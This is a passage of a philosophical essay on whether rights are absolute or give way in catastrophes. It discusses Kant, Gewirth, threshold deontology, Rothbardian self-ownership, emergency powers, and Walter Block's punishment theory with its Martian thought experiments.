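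The definition explains why a disaster gives nobody a right to another person's property. It does not show that rights must outweigh everything else, such as the survival of millions. Thomson, for example, could agree that you keep your right to the medicine despite the child's need, and still say that the need outweighs the right. To rule this out, Kant needs his further claim that duties of right are unconditional. Even sympathetic readers can find the result hard to accept. Bertram (2010), in *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism*, praises Ripstein's book *Force and Freedom* as probably the best account of Kant's politics that English readers will get, but reports feeling revulsion at what the system implies.

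### The murderer at the door

The most notorious example of Kant's strictness is his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, a reply to the writer Benjamin Constant. In it, a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and only a confident lie might save your friend. Kant says that if you answer, you must answer truthfully. Timmermann (2025) writes in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that this essay has done more than any of Kant's other works to scare students away from his moral theory, and that interpreters have called it "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

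Kant's essay on lying to a murderer is a poor guide to his view of individual rights, because the murderer has no right that the lie would violate. In *The Science of Right*, published in the same year, Kant counts an untruth as a legal wrong only if it directly deprives someone of what is his, as a false claim about a contract might. Otherwise, listeners are free to believe it or not. In the essay, he argues that a lie wrongs humanity in general, because contracts depend on people being able to trust what others declare. His argument doesn't oblige you to help the murderer. You may bar the door and use force if he attacks, but you may not lie to him.

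Kant also argues in the essay that if you tell the truth, you are not responsible for what the murderer does next. But if you lie and say that your friend has gone out, and he has in fact slipped out without your knowledge and meets the murderer in the street, Kant holds you responsible for his death.

### Abrams and the terrorists

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made a similar claim about responsibility central to his defence of absolute rights, in a 1981 article that Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992). Gewirth rules out making a right absolute by writing an exception for disasters into it. He allows other restrictions, such as limiting a right to innocent people, only if they are morally justified and make sense to ordinary people.

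In Gewirth's example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. The threat is credible because they have already murdered several prominent residents, and they showed the weapons to a kidnapped scientist, then released him to tell the public. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse, although thousands of people may die.

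He then has to explain why Abrams does not violate those people's rights by refusing. He tries three familiar answers and finds that none of them is enough by itself:

- Abrams foresees the deaths but does not intend them. The same is true of a manufacturer whose food additives cause cancer, and he is still responsible for the deaths.
- Abrams does not kill the residents but only lets them die. Yet someone who could throw a rope to a drowning man and fails to do so is also to blame.
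- Abrams puts respect for persons above good consequences. But it is unclear how he respects the residents if he lets them die when he could have saved them.

Gewirth therefore adds the "principle of the intervening action". Under this principle, if my action leads to harm only through the later action of someone else, who knows the circumstances and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly, that person is responsible for the harm and I am not. Critics blamed Martin Luther King Jr. for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights marches, and Gewirth replies that the opponents who caused them were to blame. In the same way, the terrorists are responsible if they bomb the city.

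He wants Abrams to take the danger seriously. A "concrete" absolutist would negotiate, have the police search for the bomb, and remember that giving in may only encourage further demands, as it did when European leaders gave in to Hitler at Munich. But if Abrams could not save both his mother and the city, such an absolutist would probably still tell him to refuse, according to Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of class notes on the article.

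Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle with a much less important demand, in which the terrorists will bomb the city unless Abrams breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch. If he keeps the promise, their action still comes between his choice and the deaths, so under the principle he is not responsible for them. Yet Gewirth himself says that we should obviously break an unimportant promise to save innocent hostages. The principle could be limited to cases where someone's rights are at stake, but Pomona College points out that this restriction would need its own justification. Green also considers what follows if Abrams obeys the original demand. Read literally, the principle then implies that the terrorists are not responsible for the mother's death, because her son's action comes between their threat and the harm.

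These cases are a serious problem for Gewirth, because he rests his conclusion on the principle. He also claims that nobody may violate a right to protect other rights that are no more important, however many people need protection. People who believe in a catastrophe exception are unlikely to accept this side constraint.

Disasters that nobody chooses raise a further difficulty. Suppose there are no terrorists, but a plague is spreading through the city and Abrams can make a cure only by killing his mother. No one else's action comes between his refusal and the deaths, so the principle does not relieve him of responsibility. Gewirth would probably still forbid the killing, because he extends the mother's right to all innocent people, who must never become the intended victims of a "homicidal project". But he has no explanation for why the plague deaths would not be Abrams's fault. He sets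 aside the case of a runaway trolley whose driver must hit either one person or five, because a sudden crisis is not a project, and he does not discuss epidemics or asteroids.

Gewirth's view would also disappoint most libertarians. He ranks rights by how necessary they are for human action, so the right not to be lied to gives way to the right not to be killed, and stealing may be justified if it is the only way to save an innocent life. This ranking would justify lying to the murderer in Kant's example and probably breaking into the vaccine laboratory.

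### Why Kant wanted a state

Kant would also disappoint Rothbard's followers, because his strictness about rights leads him to conclude that everyone has a duty to live under a state. He argues that even well-meaning people disagree about what is just, and without a state no judge has authority over both sides of a dispute. A settler who fences a field therefore owns it only provisionally until a public law confirms his claim. No one is obliged to leave his neighbour's possessions alone without a guarantee that the neighbour will do the same. People who cannot avoid dealing with one another must therefore accept common laws and courts, and may force others to accept them too.

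Rothbard's school would reject the first step of this argument, because it holds that a settler owns a field outright as soon as he homesteads it. It would also regard forcing a peaceful neighbour into a state as aggression. Kant admits that people who insist on living without law do each other no injustice even when they fight, but he says they are greatly in the wrong for remaining in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. He adds that you need not wait for your neighbour to attack before compelling him to leave that condition. Anyone who thinks force is justified only in response to an attack will see this as the weakest point in his case.

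Kant thinks a state's taxes are not theft. The sovereign may tax people for purposes connected with their own preservation, including relief for the poor, and the payments must be compulsory because voluntary gifts are not enough. When the state is in imminent danger, the sovereign may also impose a forced loan that existing law does not provide for. Subjects may complain about unjust taxes but may not resist them. So even if a Kantian state had to leave the vaccine owner her doses, it could tax her along with everyone else to build its own laboratory.

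## Why refuse any threshold?

Kant held that duties of right are unconditional, and Rothbard treated them as unconditional in his theory. Neither said much against the milder view that rights have thresholds, which Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, thinks is the form of deontology that appeals to most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six ways for a deontologist to deal with moral catastrophes and calls only two of them very plausible: accepting the catastrophe, as absolutists do, and adopting a threshold.

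Absolutists can therefore argue for their position by attacking thresholds. But a reader who rejects thresholds may reject constraints too, and conclude that we should always do whatever has the best results.

### One more person in danger

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), attacked the view of Michael Moore, with whom he later wrote the Stanford entry. Moore had defended a threshold in an article on torture, and thought that beyond it the killing or torture of an innocent person might even be obligatory. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. The objection then runs:

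1. If rights have a threshold, one more person in danger can turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one.
2. Nothing about the number 1,000, as opposed to 999 or 2,000, could explain so great a change.
3. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.
4. So rights have no threshold.

Alexander adds that a threshold of 1,000 lives would have a strange consequence. If 999 people are in danger, a rescuer may not kill an innocent person to save them. But perhaps he could pull one more person into danger to reach 1,000, then kill the innocent person and save everyone else.

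The usual reply is that a boundary can exist without being precise. Some men are plainly bald and others are not, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, killing one person to save two might be clearly wrong and killing one to save a million clearly permissible, with doubtful cases in between.

Ellis grants that right might shade into wrong gradually, but he argues that a vague threshold needs a reason just as much as an exact one. He imagines hijackers who will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless you murder someone. If a philosopher says the murder becomes permissible somewhere between 50 and 60 lives, a range of 7 to 20 would have no less support. Any exact line between red and orange is also arbitrary, but people's agreement settles roughly where it belongs. Agreement cannot settle a moral question, because a person must be able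 to judge the morality of his own society.

Ellis traces the problem to the lack of a common measure. Deontologists say that murder is wrong in itself, whatever its results, so it is hard to see how they could weigh its wrongness against the badness of 400 deaths. He contrasts this with the case of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to protect people's lives and safety, and the driver's excuse concerns the same things, so people who disagree about the case at least know which facts matter.

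Moore answered Alexander in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in a 2018 collection that Heidi Hurd edited. He argues that constraints defeat good consequences in everyday cases because the more stringent obligation wins. When two lives are at stake, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save, but when the stakes are high enough, the order reverses. The same rule covers both situations, so deontologists did not just tack on a threshold to escape embarrassing examples.

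The philosopher Samantha Brennan adds that the threshold should depend on how serious the right is. It takes much less to justify punching someone on the nose than killing them. This "sliding scale" explains why thresholds differ, but not why any of them lies where it does. Moore concedes that he needs an account of stringency that does not assume the answer, and Ellis would say that this was the original problem. A sliding scale may also give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that counts harm you cause more heavily than harm you fail to prevent.

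Another possible reply comes from work on a related problem. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) discuss how much of a property, such as a mental capacity, a being needs before it matters morally. Like Ellis, they reject the answer that the threshold is merely vague. They argue that crossing it makes only a moderate difference. A defender of thresholds for rights could say something similar using Thomson's account, on which a right still exists after something outweighs it. The victim at 1,000 lives would keep a claim to compensation, as he would have at 999. But this helps more with a broken medicine box than with a killing, since the person who dies at 1,000 lives would have lived at 999.

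Libertarian absolutists are in a weak position to call thresholds arbitrary, because their own theory needs similar lines. Rothbard forbids a shopkeeper to shoot a boy for stealing bubble gum but allows lethal force against a man who attacks someone's life. Somewhere between these cases, a threat becomes serious enough to justify killing, and Rothbard gives no formula for finding that point. Block avoids this line by letting the shopkeeper shoot, but he still needs to say how much clearing and planting makes a settler the owner of a field.

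An absolutist might answer that courts can settle such details by convention. Ellis proposes much the same solution for thresholds. A legislature that allowed killing in extreme cases would choose an arbitrary figure within a range set by the law's purpose. He suggests that we think of moral requirements in the same way, as a residue of the law that courts and police cannot practically enforce. Rothbard's school could not accept this, because it holds that rights exist before any legislature and do not serve a further aim. Ellis himself finds absolutism hard to believe, and thinks we should keep the middle ground and accept some arbitrariness.

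### The human race minus one

Borer's worry is less about where a threshold lies than about whether it will hold. His warning that a single violation leaves "no logical limit" to justified violence comes from a footnote that Block quotes. Block presses the point with a series of cases about the non-aggression principle:

1. Suppose you may violate the principle to save the entire human race.
2. Then you may also violate it to save the entire human race minus one person, and then minus two, and so on.
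3. No step in the series is a principled place to stop.
4. So you may violate the principle for any good cause, and libertarianism is finished.

Borer avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first step. Block is unwilling to give up mankind, so he proposes instead that the rescuer may act but must then face punishment.

The series is flawed because it also works in reverse, which Block does not mention. Suppose you may not violate the principle to save one person. If one more life never makes a difference, you may not violate it to save two, or three, or eventually the entire human race. Block rejects that result, so he cannot think that reasoning one life at a time is reliable. A heap of sand raises the same puzzle, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

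Bryan Caplan suggested the presumption view to Block as an alternative to absolutism. In a passage Block quotes, Caplan argues that every absolute moral theory, except trivial ones such as "always do the right thing", faces devastating counterexamples. Someone who holds the presumption view can think that most of the reasons governments give for using force are too weak to defeat the presumption. Such a libertarian can oppose drug laws and tariffs as firmly as Rothbard did and still be willing to shoot open the Coca-Cola machine.

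Michael Huemer describes how such an exception can have limits. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a lifeboat that is filling with water while the other passengers refuse to bail. He thinks you may force them to bail at gunpoint if nothing else will save the boat, but you may not then use the gun to make a passenger stop eating unhealthy food. The emergency justifies only the force it requires, and the presumption against force still applies to everything else. Rothbard would call the man with the gun an aggressor, since the passengers own their labour, but Huemer's example still shows that someone can accept one use of force without accepting the next.

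Huemer gives no formula for how much harm is enough. He relies on widely shared judgements about cases, which become less certain as the cases become less familiar. Borer's footnote is therefore partly right. If the permitted amount of force rises with the stakes, each case has a limit, but no single limit applies to all cases. A man who believes, perhaps wrongly, that the whole future of humanity depends on him could excuse almost anything.

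Block also writes that "eventually" we would violate the principle for many causes. This sounds more like a prediction about how people behave than a logical point. If so, he needs evidence about how people use exceptions, and a carefully defined exception might prove him wrong.

### Losses that nobody suffers

Nozick gave a different reason for side constraints. He wrote that when we sacrifice one person for the benefit of society, no larger being called society enjoys the benefit. There are only other individuals, and we have used one of them for the rest. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and an absolutist can turn it into an argument against adding up lives:

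1. Every loss is a loss to some particular person.
2. Nobody suffers the combined loss of a thousand people.
3. So a thousand deaths do not make up one greater loss that could outweigh a person's right.
4. So no number of deaths can justify violating that right.

If this argument works, it rules out every threshold, however high, but it also has implications that most absolutists don't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it to a siding, where it will kill one. If losses never add up, five deaths are no worse than one, and the bystander has no reason to divert it. If the trolley were heading for the one worker, he would have no reason not to turn it towards the five. In 1977 John Taurek defended the view that numbers don't count, but few deontologists have followed him. A charity that accepted his view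 would have no reason to send its vaccines to a city of a million people instead of a village of ten.

A more cautious absolutist could let numbers count when we choose whom to help, but forbid us to use anyone as a means of helping. This rule explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, since the surgeon needs the patient's body. But it permits a bystander to turn a trolley away from five workers and kill one on a siding, because the five would survive even if the siding were empty. The non-aggression principle seems to forbid turning the trolley, since the worker on the siding never agreed to it. A libertarian who wants to protect him needs some further argument.

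Even if using people is wrong, it also doesn't follow that the ban on it is absolute. The fact that a person has only one life explains why using him wrongs him, but not why that wrong is worse than a million deaths. Nozick, who did more than anyone to popularize the argument, left open whether rights have an exception for catastrophe.

Alexander makes the ban harder to combine with a threshold. He complains that threshold deontologists treat people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached, as though their separateness had stopped mattering. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies with two cases. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb, but only by killing an innocent bystander in whom someone has hidden the detonator. Each saves a net 10,000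 lives. We would admire Claudia for giving gladly, but it would disturb us if Janik killed the bystander with the same enthusiasm.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, which mixes guilt and shame with pride and anguish. Regret is too weak, because Janik chose to kill. Ordinary remorse implies that he should have acted otherwise, and Johnson thinks he should not have. She sees tragic remorse as a sign that the constraint still applies and that Janik still respects the person he killed.

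This plausibly describes how a decent person would feel, but it does not show that the killing was permissible. An absolutist can explain Janik's guilt more simply by saying that he did something wrong. Johnson has a better answer to the word "expendable", which is that nobody mourns a used battery or owes it reparations, whereas Janik may owe the bystander both.

A recent argument against constraints also starts from the separateness of persons. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, summarizes a paper by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. In the familiar case, deontologists say that you may not push one person off a footbridge to stop a train from killing two others. Suppose all three are shut inside suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Each has a one-in-three chance of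 surviving if you do nothing and a two-in-three chance if you push the suitcase off the bridge. So pushing improves everyone's prospects, and you can justify it to each person separately without adding up benefits across people.

A libertarian can reply that a benefit is not consent, since a stranger may not put your savings into even a good investment without asking. This reply works for Rothbard. It works less well for Borer, because Borer defines the non-aggression principle by the owner's preferences, and all three people would presumably prefer that you push.

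Stelzig gives a real example in which it matters whether we know who the victim is. When he wrote in 1998, two dozen workers had died building a water tunnel for New York City, and he expected about forty more deaths. Most people thought the city could continue. But if a cave-in trapped one worker, the city would have to stop building over her, almost regardless of the cost. An absolutist would stress that the workers had accepted the danger for high pay, but Stelzig thinks this is only part of the explanation. In most catastrophes, people know whose rights stand in the way. The crowd outside the vaccine laboratory knows who owns the doses, so the suitcase example does little to support its case.

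### Does full ownership leave any room?

Many libertarians would say that they don't need to compare losses, because the answer follows from self-ownership. Rothbard argued for self-ownership by elimination:

1. Either each person fully owns himself, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone, or some people own others.
2. If everyone owned a share of everyone, nobody could act without the permission of all the rest.
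3. If some people owned others, the arrangement would discriminate without justification.
4. So each person fully owns himself.
5. Full ownership leaves no part of a person for others to use in an emergency, so the right has no exceptions.

Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, objects to the first step. Lawyers have long understood ownership as a bundle of separate rights that can be combined in different ways. A woman might have strong rights over her body and also a duty to help in a dire emergency. She might be free to sell her labour but not her kidneys, or might owe a modest tax on her wages. Zwolinski points out that most people hold views like these, none of which appears among Rothbard's three options.

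Block had answered an earlier version of this criticism by comparing the options to left- and right-handedness, which remain useful categories even though some people are ambidextrous. Zwolinski replies that Rothbard was arguing by elimination, not just sorting people into categories. An argument that everyone must be right-handed because being left-handed is unacceptable fails if even one person is ambidextrous. Block also considered a scheme in which each of us owns 99% of himself and everyone else owns the remaining 1%, and dismissed it as communism with different percentages. But a narrow duty to help in emergencies does not give anyone a share in your daily decisions.

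Rothbard also argues from the example of Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. Crusoe naturally controls his own body, and Rothbard infers that he owns it. Zwolinski objects that a thief controls the purse he has stolen without owning it. Block replies that the thief owns the purse in fact though not by right. Zwolinski accepts the distinction but answers that Crusoe's control over his body would then show only that he owns it in fact.

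In his reply to partial self-ownership, Block argues that someone is always in dire need, so if need gave others a claim on us, none of us could call our lives our own. Zwolinski answers that most moral theories limit the duty to help by distance, ability and cost. A duty to rescue a child drowning at your feet does not oblige you to spend your life fighting famine abroad. Block's argument has even less force against a catastrophe exception, because threats to the survival of the human race are rare.

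Zwolinski also explains why Rothbard's theory can seem to leave no loss of freedom that could justify an exception. For Rothbard, a person is free when nobody invades her body or legitimate property. By this definition, a traveller who freezes to death outside a locked cabin has not lost any freedom. Zwolinski thinks the definition hides a real conflict. In his example, a single company fairly buys whole cities and tells the residents what they may wear, read and say, yet Rothbard would have to call them free.

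Zwolinski concludes that libertarianism needs a better foundation, not that it is false. Someone might defend full self-ownership on other grounds, and that principle would exclude every threshold. But they would have to show why self-ownership is full, because anyone who accepts an emergency exception already denies that it is full in that sense.

### Who may declare an emergency?

Many people who care little about the theory of ownership still fear catastrophe exceptions, because somebody has to decide when they apply:

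1. An exception for emergencies gives someone the power to judge that there is an emergency.
2. The people who make this judgement often gain from it.
3. They will therefore find emergencies that do not exist, or keep their powers after real ones have passed.
4. So nobody should have the power to override rights in an emergency.

Lord Coleridge relied on this reasoning in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the case that Rothbard cited. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic and left four people in a small boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks, the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and very ill. The other three ate him, and a ship rescued them four days later. Some deontologists would permit the killing, on the ground that it only hastened a death that was coming anyway. But a rule against using people would forbid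 it, because the survivors needed the boy's body.

Coleridge feared that a defence of necessity would become an excuse for terrible crimes. The men had chosen the weakest person in the boat, and he saw no more need to kill the boy than one of the adults. He did not claim that he would have behaved better. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he said. The court sentenced Dudley and his mate, Edwin Stephens, to death, but Coleridge noted that the Crown could show mercy, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

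The court kept a rule with no exception for necessity, and a different authority then softened the outcome without changing the rule. Kant allowed something similar when he let a sovereign deport murderers as an act of grace. Such an arrangement deters people from inventing emergencies, but it does not show that every act the rule forbids is wrong.

Carl Schmitt, whose argument about a community under invasion appeared earlier, thought the need for someone to decide counted against absolute rights. His targets included Benjamin Constant, whose view on lying Kant had disputed. Schmitt added that even in peacetime a state taxes people to pay for defence and courts, so even a minimal state limits rights.

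David Gordon, writing for the Mises Institute, points out that Rothbard agreed with Schmitt that the state and absolute rights were incompatible, but rejected the state instead of the rights. An appeal to the state's needs therefore cannot persuade him. Someone would have to show him that people could not survive without a state, which depends on how well voluntary defence works. Gordon also remarks that giving a leader the power to declare emergencies turned out badly for both Germany and Schmitt.

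German history supports him. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government used the constitution's emergency article to suspend freedom of the press, the privacy of the mail and protection from arbitrary arrest. The decree remained in force until the regime fell in 1945. Democracies have also been slow to give up emergency measures. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for the war and kept them until 1952. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years after the American hostages came home. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and then shrank, but not to its former size.

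Other emergency powers do end. The United States ended its national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023, about three years after declaring it, and wartime governments have usually stopped rationing food eventually. Examples cannot establish how often emergency powers outlast their purpose, but they show that the danger is real and depends on the kind of power and who can end it. A decree that its author can extend indefinitely is more dangerous than one that expires unless a legislature renews it.

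This evidence supports a strict rule for officials, but not absolute rights. The argument depends on results, because its reason for denying people a power is that they would misuse it. If an honest and well-informed judge could decide each case, the argument would give her no reason to let a city die. It also does not apply in the same way to a freezing traveller, who can see the danger for herself and gains no lasting power over anyone by breaking into a cabin. Abolishing the state would not remove the problem, because a private defence company would also have to judge when its clients were under threat, and would have its own reasons to exaggerate the danger.

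### A line at extinction

Fears about slippery slopes and self-interested judges are reasons to draw an exception narrowly. A law could set a very high threshold in advance, leave the decision to someone who does not benefit, allow only the force the emergency requires, and compensate the people whose rights it overrides. Borer and Coleridge give good reasons to reject an exception without these safeguards, but their case against one that has them is much weaker.

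Alexander's objection is harder to answer by careful drafting, because one can ask of any figure why it is not one higher or lower. But there is a reason for one possible threshold, the survival of humanity. If everyone dies, there will be no later generations, so more is at stake than the number of people who die today. This also answers Block's series, since saving all but one person still saves the human race, while saving only one person does not. Nobody knows how few survivors could rebuild, but the answer depends on biology and luck, so the range is not arbitrary in the way that 50 to 60 hostages would be.

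Such a threshold would let the officer in *Dr. Strangelove* shoot open the Coca-Cola machine, but not let the crowd into the laboratory during an epidemic that threatened to kill a million people but not everyone. Anyone who finds that intolerable needs a lower threshold and would have to justify where they set it with something like Moore's account of stringency.

An absolutist can refuse even a threshold set at human extinction, but he then needs a premise that rules out every threshold. He can say that people own themselves without qualification, which Rothbard did not prove. Or he can say that losses to different people never add up, but then he must accept that he has no reason to save five workers instead of one.

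## Can someone save the world and then accept punishment?

Walter Block hopes to avoid accepting a threshold by letting a rescuer save mankind and then punishing him. To do this, he changes what the non-aggression principle is about. On his punishment theory, libertarianism determines whom people may punish for aggression, but not what anyone should do in an emergency.

### A tax cut that ends the world

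Block (2010), in *Is There an “Anomalous” Section of the Laffer Curve?*, starts from a puzzle about taxes. The Laffer curve relates tax rates to the revenue they bring in. When rates are very high, a cut can encourage so much more work and investment that the government collects more revenue. A libertarian wants lower taxes but does not want a richer government. Legalizing drugs creates the same difficulty, because the government could then tax them. So does ending a military draft, because Block assumes that with a volunteer army the United States could have fought in Vietnam for longer and killed more people.

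Block then imagines that the American government would spend the extra revenue from a tax cut on an attack on Mars, and that the Martians, who are far stronger, would respond by destroying the Earth. Without that money, the government would not attack. A tax cut, which libertarians normally support without hesitation, would therefore kill everyone. He writes that justice though the heavens fall "cannot, must not" be all there is to libertarianism.

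In Block's story, some libertarians stop the tax cut and so save the planet. Block still counts them as criminals, because they have in effect stolen the money that taxpayers would have kept. A grateful world holds a ticker-tape parade for them and then punishes them to the full extent of the law. As good libertarians, they accept the punishment. Block thinks this satisfies both utilitarians, who want whatever does the most good overall, and people who believe in strict rights.

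To allow for the parade, Block stops treating the non-aggression principle as a ban on aggression and treats it as a rule for punishing it. On this reading, libertarians as such do not care whether a would-be murderer kills anyone, but they will punish him if he does. They may still condemn murder as moralists, though Block thinks only a credible threat of force will stop people who ignore moral appeals.

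Block uses Kant's terms to describe the change, calling the old rule a categorical imperative, which binds unconditionally, and his own version a hypothetical one. The second label fits badly, because a hypothetical imperative is an instruction for getting something you want, such as "train hard if you want to win the race." "If you shoot the machine, you must pay" sets a penalty but doesn't address whether to shoot.

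### Paying for the machine, and for Joe

Block uses the Coca-Cola machine in *Dr. Strangelove* as his example of a minor rights violation. He recalls that audiences laugh when a character protests that the machine is private property, and he takes their laughter as a serious objection to any principle that would let the world be destroyed to protect the machine. On his theory, the soldier should shoot it open and then pay for it.

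The soldier would owe more than the cost of the damage, because Block's "two teeth for a tooth" rule applies here too. Kinsella (2025), in *A Tour through Walter Block’s Oeuvre*, quotes Rothbard's example of a thief who has stolen $15,000 and must return it and pay the victim another $15,000. Block (2025), in *Rejoinder to Dominiak on Crime, Punishment, and Libertarianism*, adds the cost of catching the offender and a payment for scaring the victim, but nothing else. If the shot does $1,000 of damage, the soldier owes at least $2,000, which most people would gladly pay to prevent a nuclear war.

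In a footnote to *Libertarian Punishment Theory*, Block (2009) tells a version of the story in which Martians will blow up the Earth unless someone kills an innocent man called Joe. In his reply to Borer, Block says that a hero may kill the innocent person, and that people should thank the hero and then put him to death.

Block does not count this as self-defence, even though the Martians are threatening the hero too, because he has a separate rule against passing misfortune on to other people. Kinsella explains the rule with a lightning strike. If lightning is about to hit you, you may not divert it onto a neighbour, because the misfortune came to you first. Likewise, people whom the Martians threaten may not save themselves at Joe's expense.

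Joe's case is easier than it looks in one respect, because if nobody kills him, the Martians will kill him along with everyone else. Block imagines a similar case in which a concentration camp guard murders ten prisoners so that ninety can go free. Without him, all one hundred would have died, and Block thinks the prisoners would have preferred him to an ordinary guard even if he could save only one of them.

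But Block's view does not depend on the victim being doomed. In *Natural Rights, Human Rights, and Libertarianism*, Block (2015) describes a trolley that will kill a billion people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person who would otherwise have lived. He would still give the rescuer a medal and a parade, and then execute him unless the victim's heirs forgave him.

### A second message from Mars

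The Martians can spoil this arrangement by promising, in a second message, to renew their threat if anyone punishes the rescuer. Block, who credits the objection to Matthew Block, thought in 2009 that it proved only that clever people can invent artificial examples. A year later he admitted that he could not both save the world and keep the punishment. In a footnote he added that he was still extremist enough to tell the Martians to "go take a hike", because justice though the heavens fall "can be put off only for so long".

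Strangely, that footnote means Block would let the world end to punish Joe's killer, whom everybody has just thanked, but not to spare Joe, who has done nothing wrong. Punishing the killing therefore matters more to him than preventing it.

Block could have avoided this result in some cases by using his own rule that heirs may forgive. If Joe's heirs pardon the rescuer, nobody violates a right by leaving him unpunished. They have good reason to pardon him, since he saved their lives too. If one heir insisted on an execution, someone else could lock that heir up and accept punishment for doing so. To restore the problem, the Martians would have to send a third message forbidding punishment of anyone involved, and Block's theory would offer no solution to that.

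The philosopher David Gordon raised a simpler objection, asking Block why the rescuer should be punished at all if he is a hero. Block's answer is "because he violated the NAP" (the non-aggression principle), which he concedes is "not fully convincing" when the violation was a good thing. He still prefers this answer to saying that libertarians must oppose the rescue.

A stronger answer would be that the rescuer owes something to Joe, who never agreed to die for other people's benefit. This explains compensation better than execution. Block regards the killing as the theft of a life, which the killer must return. Kinsella reports that Block once imagined a machine that could revive a murder victim by draining the life out of the killer. Block argued that anyone who believes in restitution should be willing to use it, and so cannot object in principle to executing murderers. But no such machine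 exists, so executing the rescuer would give nothing back to Joe.

### Ask the owner

Borer replied in *Risking Aggression* that libertarians need "no new theory" because the owner's preferences settle each case. If the owner of the Coca-Cola machine wants to save the world, he wants the soldier to shoot it, so the soldier commits no aggression and deserves no punishment. If the owner would rather keep his machine intact, shooting it is aggression. A rescuer often has to guess what the owner wants, and Borer compares him to a man who kisses a woman without asking. The man has done nothing wrong if she wanted the kiss, but she has a claim against him if she did not.

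For everyday rescues, Borer's view improves on Block's. Block thinks that a man you shove out of the path of a truck may sue you for breaking his arm. On Borer's view you would normally owe him nothing, because most people would want the shove.

*Risking Aggression* also criticizes the idea that libertarians do not care whether people commit aggression. A landowner who says he doesn't mind if you cross his field, but will punish you if you do, is contradicting himself. This is a fair complaint about Block's wording but a weaker objection to his theory, because the victim can care a great deal while other libertarians only enforce the penalty.

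Block answers Borer by stipulating that the owner refuses. Borer's method then forbids the shot, which is the result Block set out to avoid. Block also objects that courts cannot base the law on secret wishes. A murder victim may have wanted to die, but a court must still treat murder as worse than shoplifting.

Borer denies that the refusal makes the world worse off overall. He argues that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's, so nobody can show that saving everyone else from nuclear war outweighs the owner's loss. But by the same reasoning, nobody can show that leaving the machine alone is better.

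Borer's best criticism concerns a story that a rabbi told Block. In the 1930s, Nazis threatened to kill everyone in a Jewish town unless the townspeople chose one of their number to die. Block thinks the town's rabbi should have given himself up or found a volunteer, neither of which violates anyone's rights. Borer asks what happens if nobody volunteers. On Block's theory, the townspeople could hold a lottery, hand over the loser and then punish themselves. Borer jokes that they might never get around to the punishment. This is a serious problem, since the people who should carry it out are the same people who deserve it.

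### Caplan's epicycle

Caplan, writing at Econlib, called punishment theory a "weird epicycle", after the small extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make a theory of circular motion fit their observations. He thinks Block uses punishment theory to patch absolutism, and that the patch fails if the Martians change their demand. Caplan would rather treat libertarianism as a presumption, which Block rejects as a slippery slope.

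Block places himself between Caplan and Borer, joking that people don't call him "Walter Moderate Block" for nothing. But a footnote in the same reply brings him much closer to Caplan. In it, he says that if repealing a drug ban would somehow lead to the end of the world, we should reduce violations of the non-aggression principle as much as possible. He therefore concludes that "the libertarian position is, paradoxically," to keep the ban.

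This treats non-aggression as a goal to promote, whereas absolutists regard it as a side constraint. It also prescribes what libertarians should do, which punishment theory was supposed to leave open. If Block allows rights violations that reduce the total number of violations, he needs to say how large the reduction must be, just as Caplan needs to say what defeats the presumption. But Caplan can let a justified rescuer go unpunished, while Block thinks the rescuer must face the penalty.

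### From "may" to "impermissible"

Block has kept the main idea since 2010 but has expressed it in different ways. In the original paper, he wrote that a rescuer *may* knock out a drowning man who is struggling against him. He also thought you could drag a would-be suicide from a bridge and hold him captive for a day, and that this was compatible with libertarianism if you were willing to accept the penalty.

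By 2015, Block was calling such rescues "good" violations that are still impermissible, and punishable if the victims or their heirs insist. He now says the proper question to ask a libertarian about the trolley is what punishment would follow, and that it is illegitimate to ask what he should do.

Block's 2015 wording is safer than his 2010 wording. Dominiak and Wysocki criticize minarchists, libertarians who accept a minimal state, for saying that the state may violate people's rights to prevent bigger violations. They object that one action cannot be both permissible and impermissible. Block left himself open to the same objection in 2010 when he described what a rescuer "may" do. His 2015 version can avoid it if "impermissible" is a legal verdict and the parade expresses a moral one.

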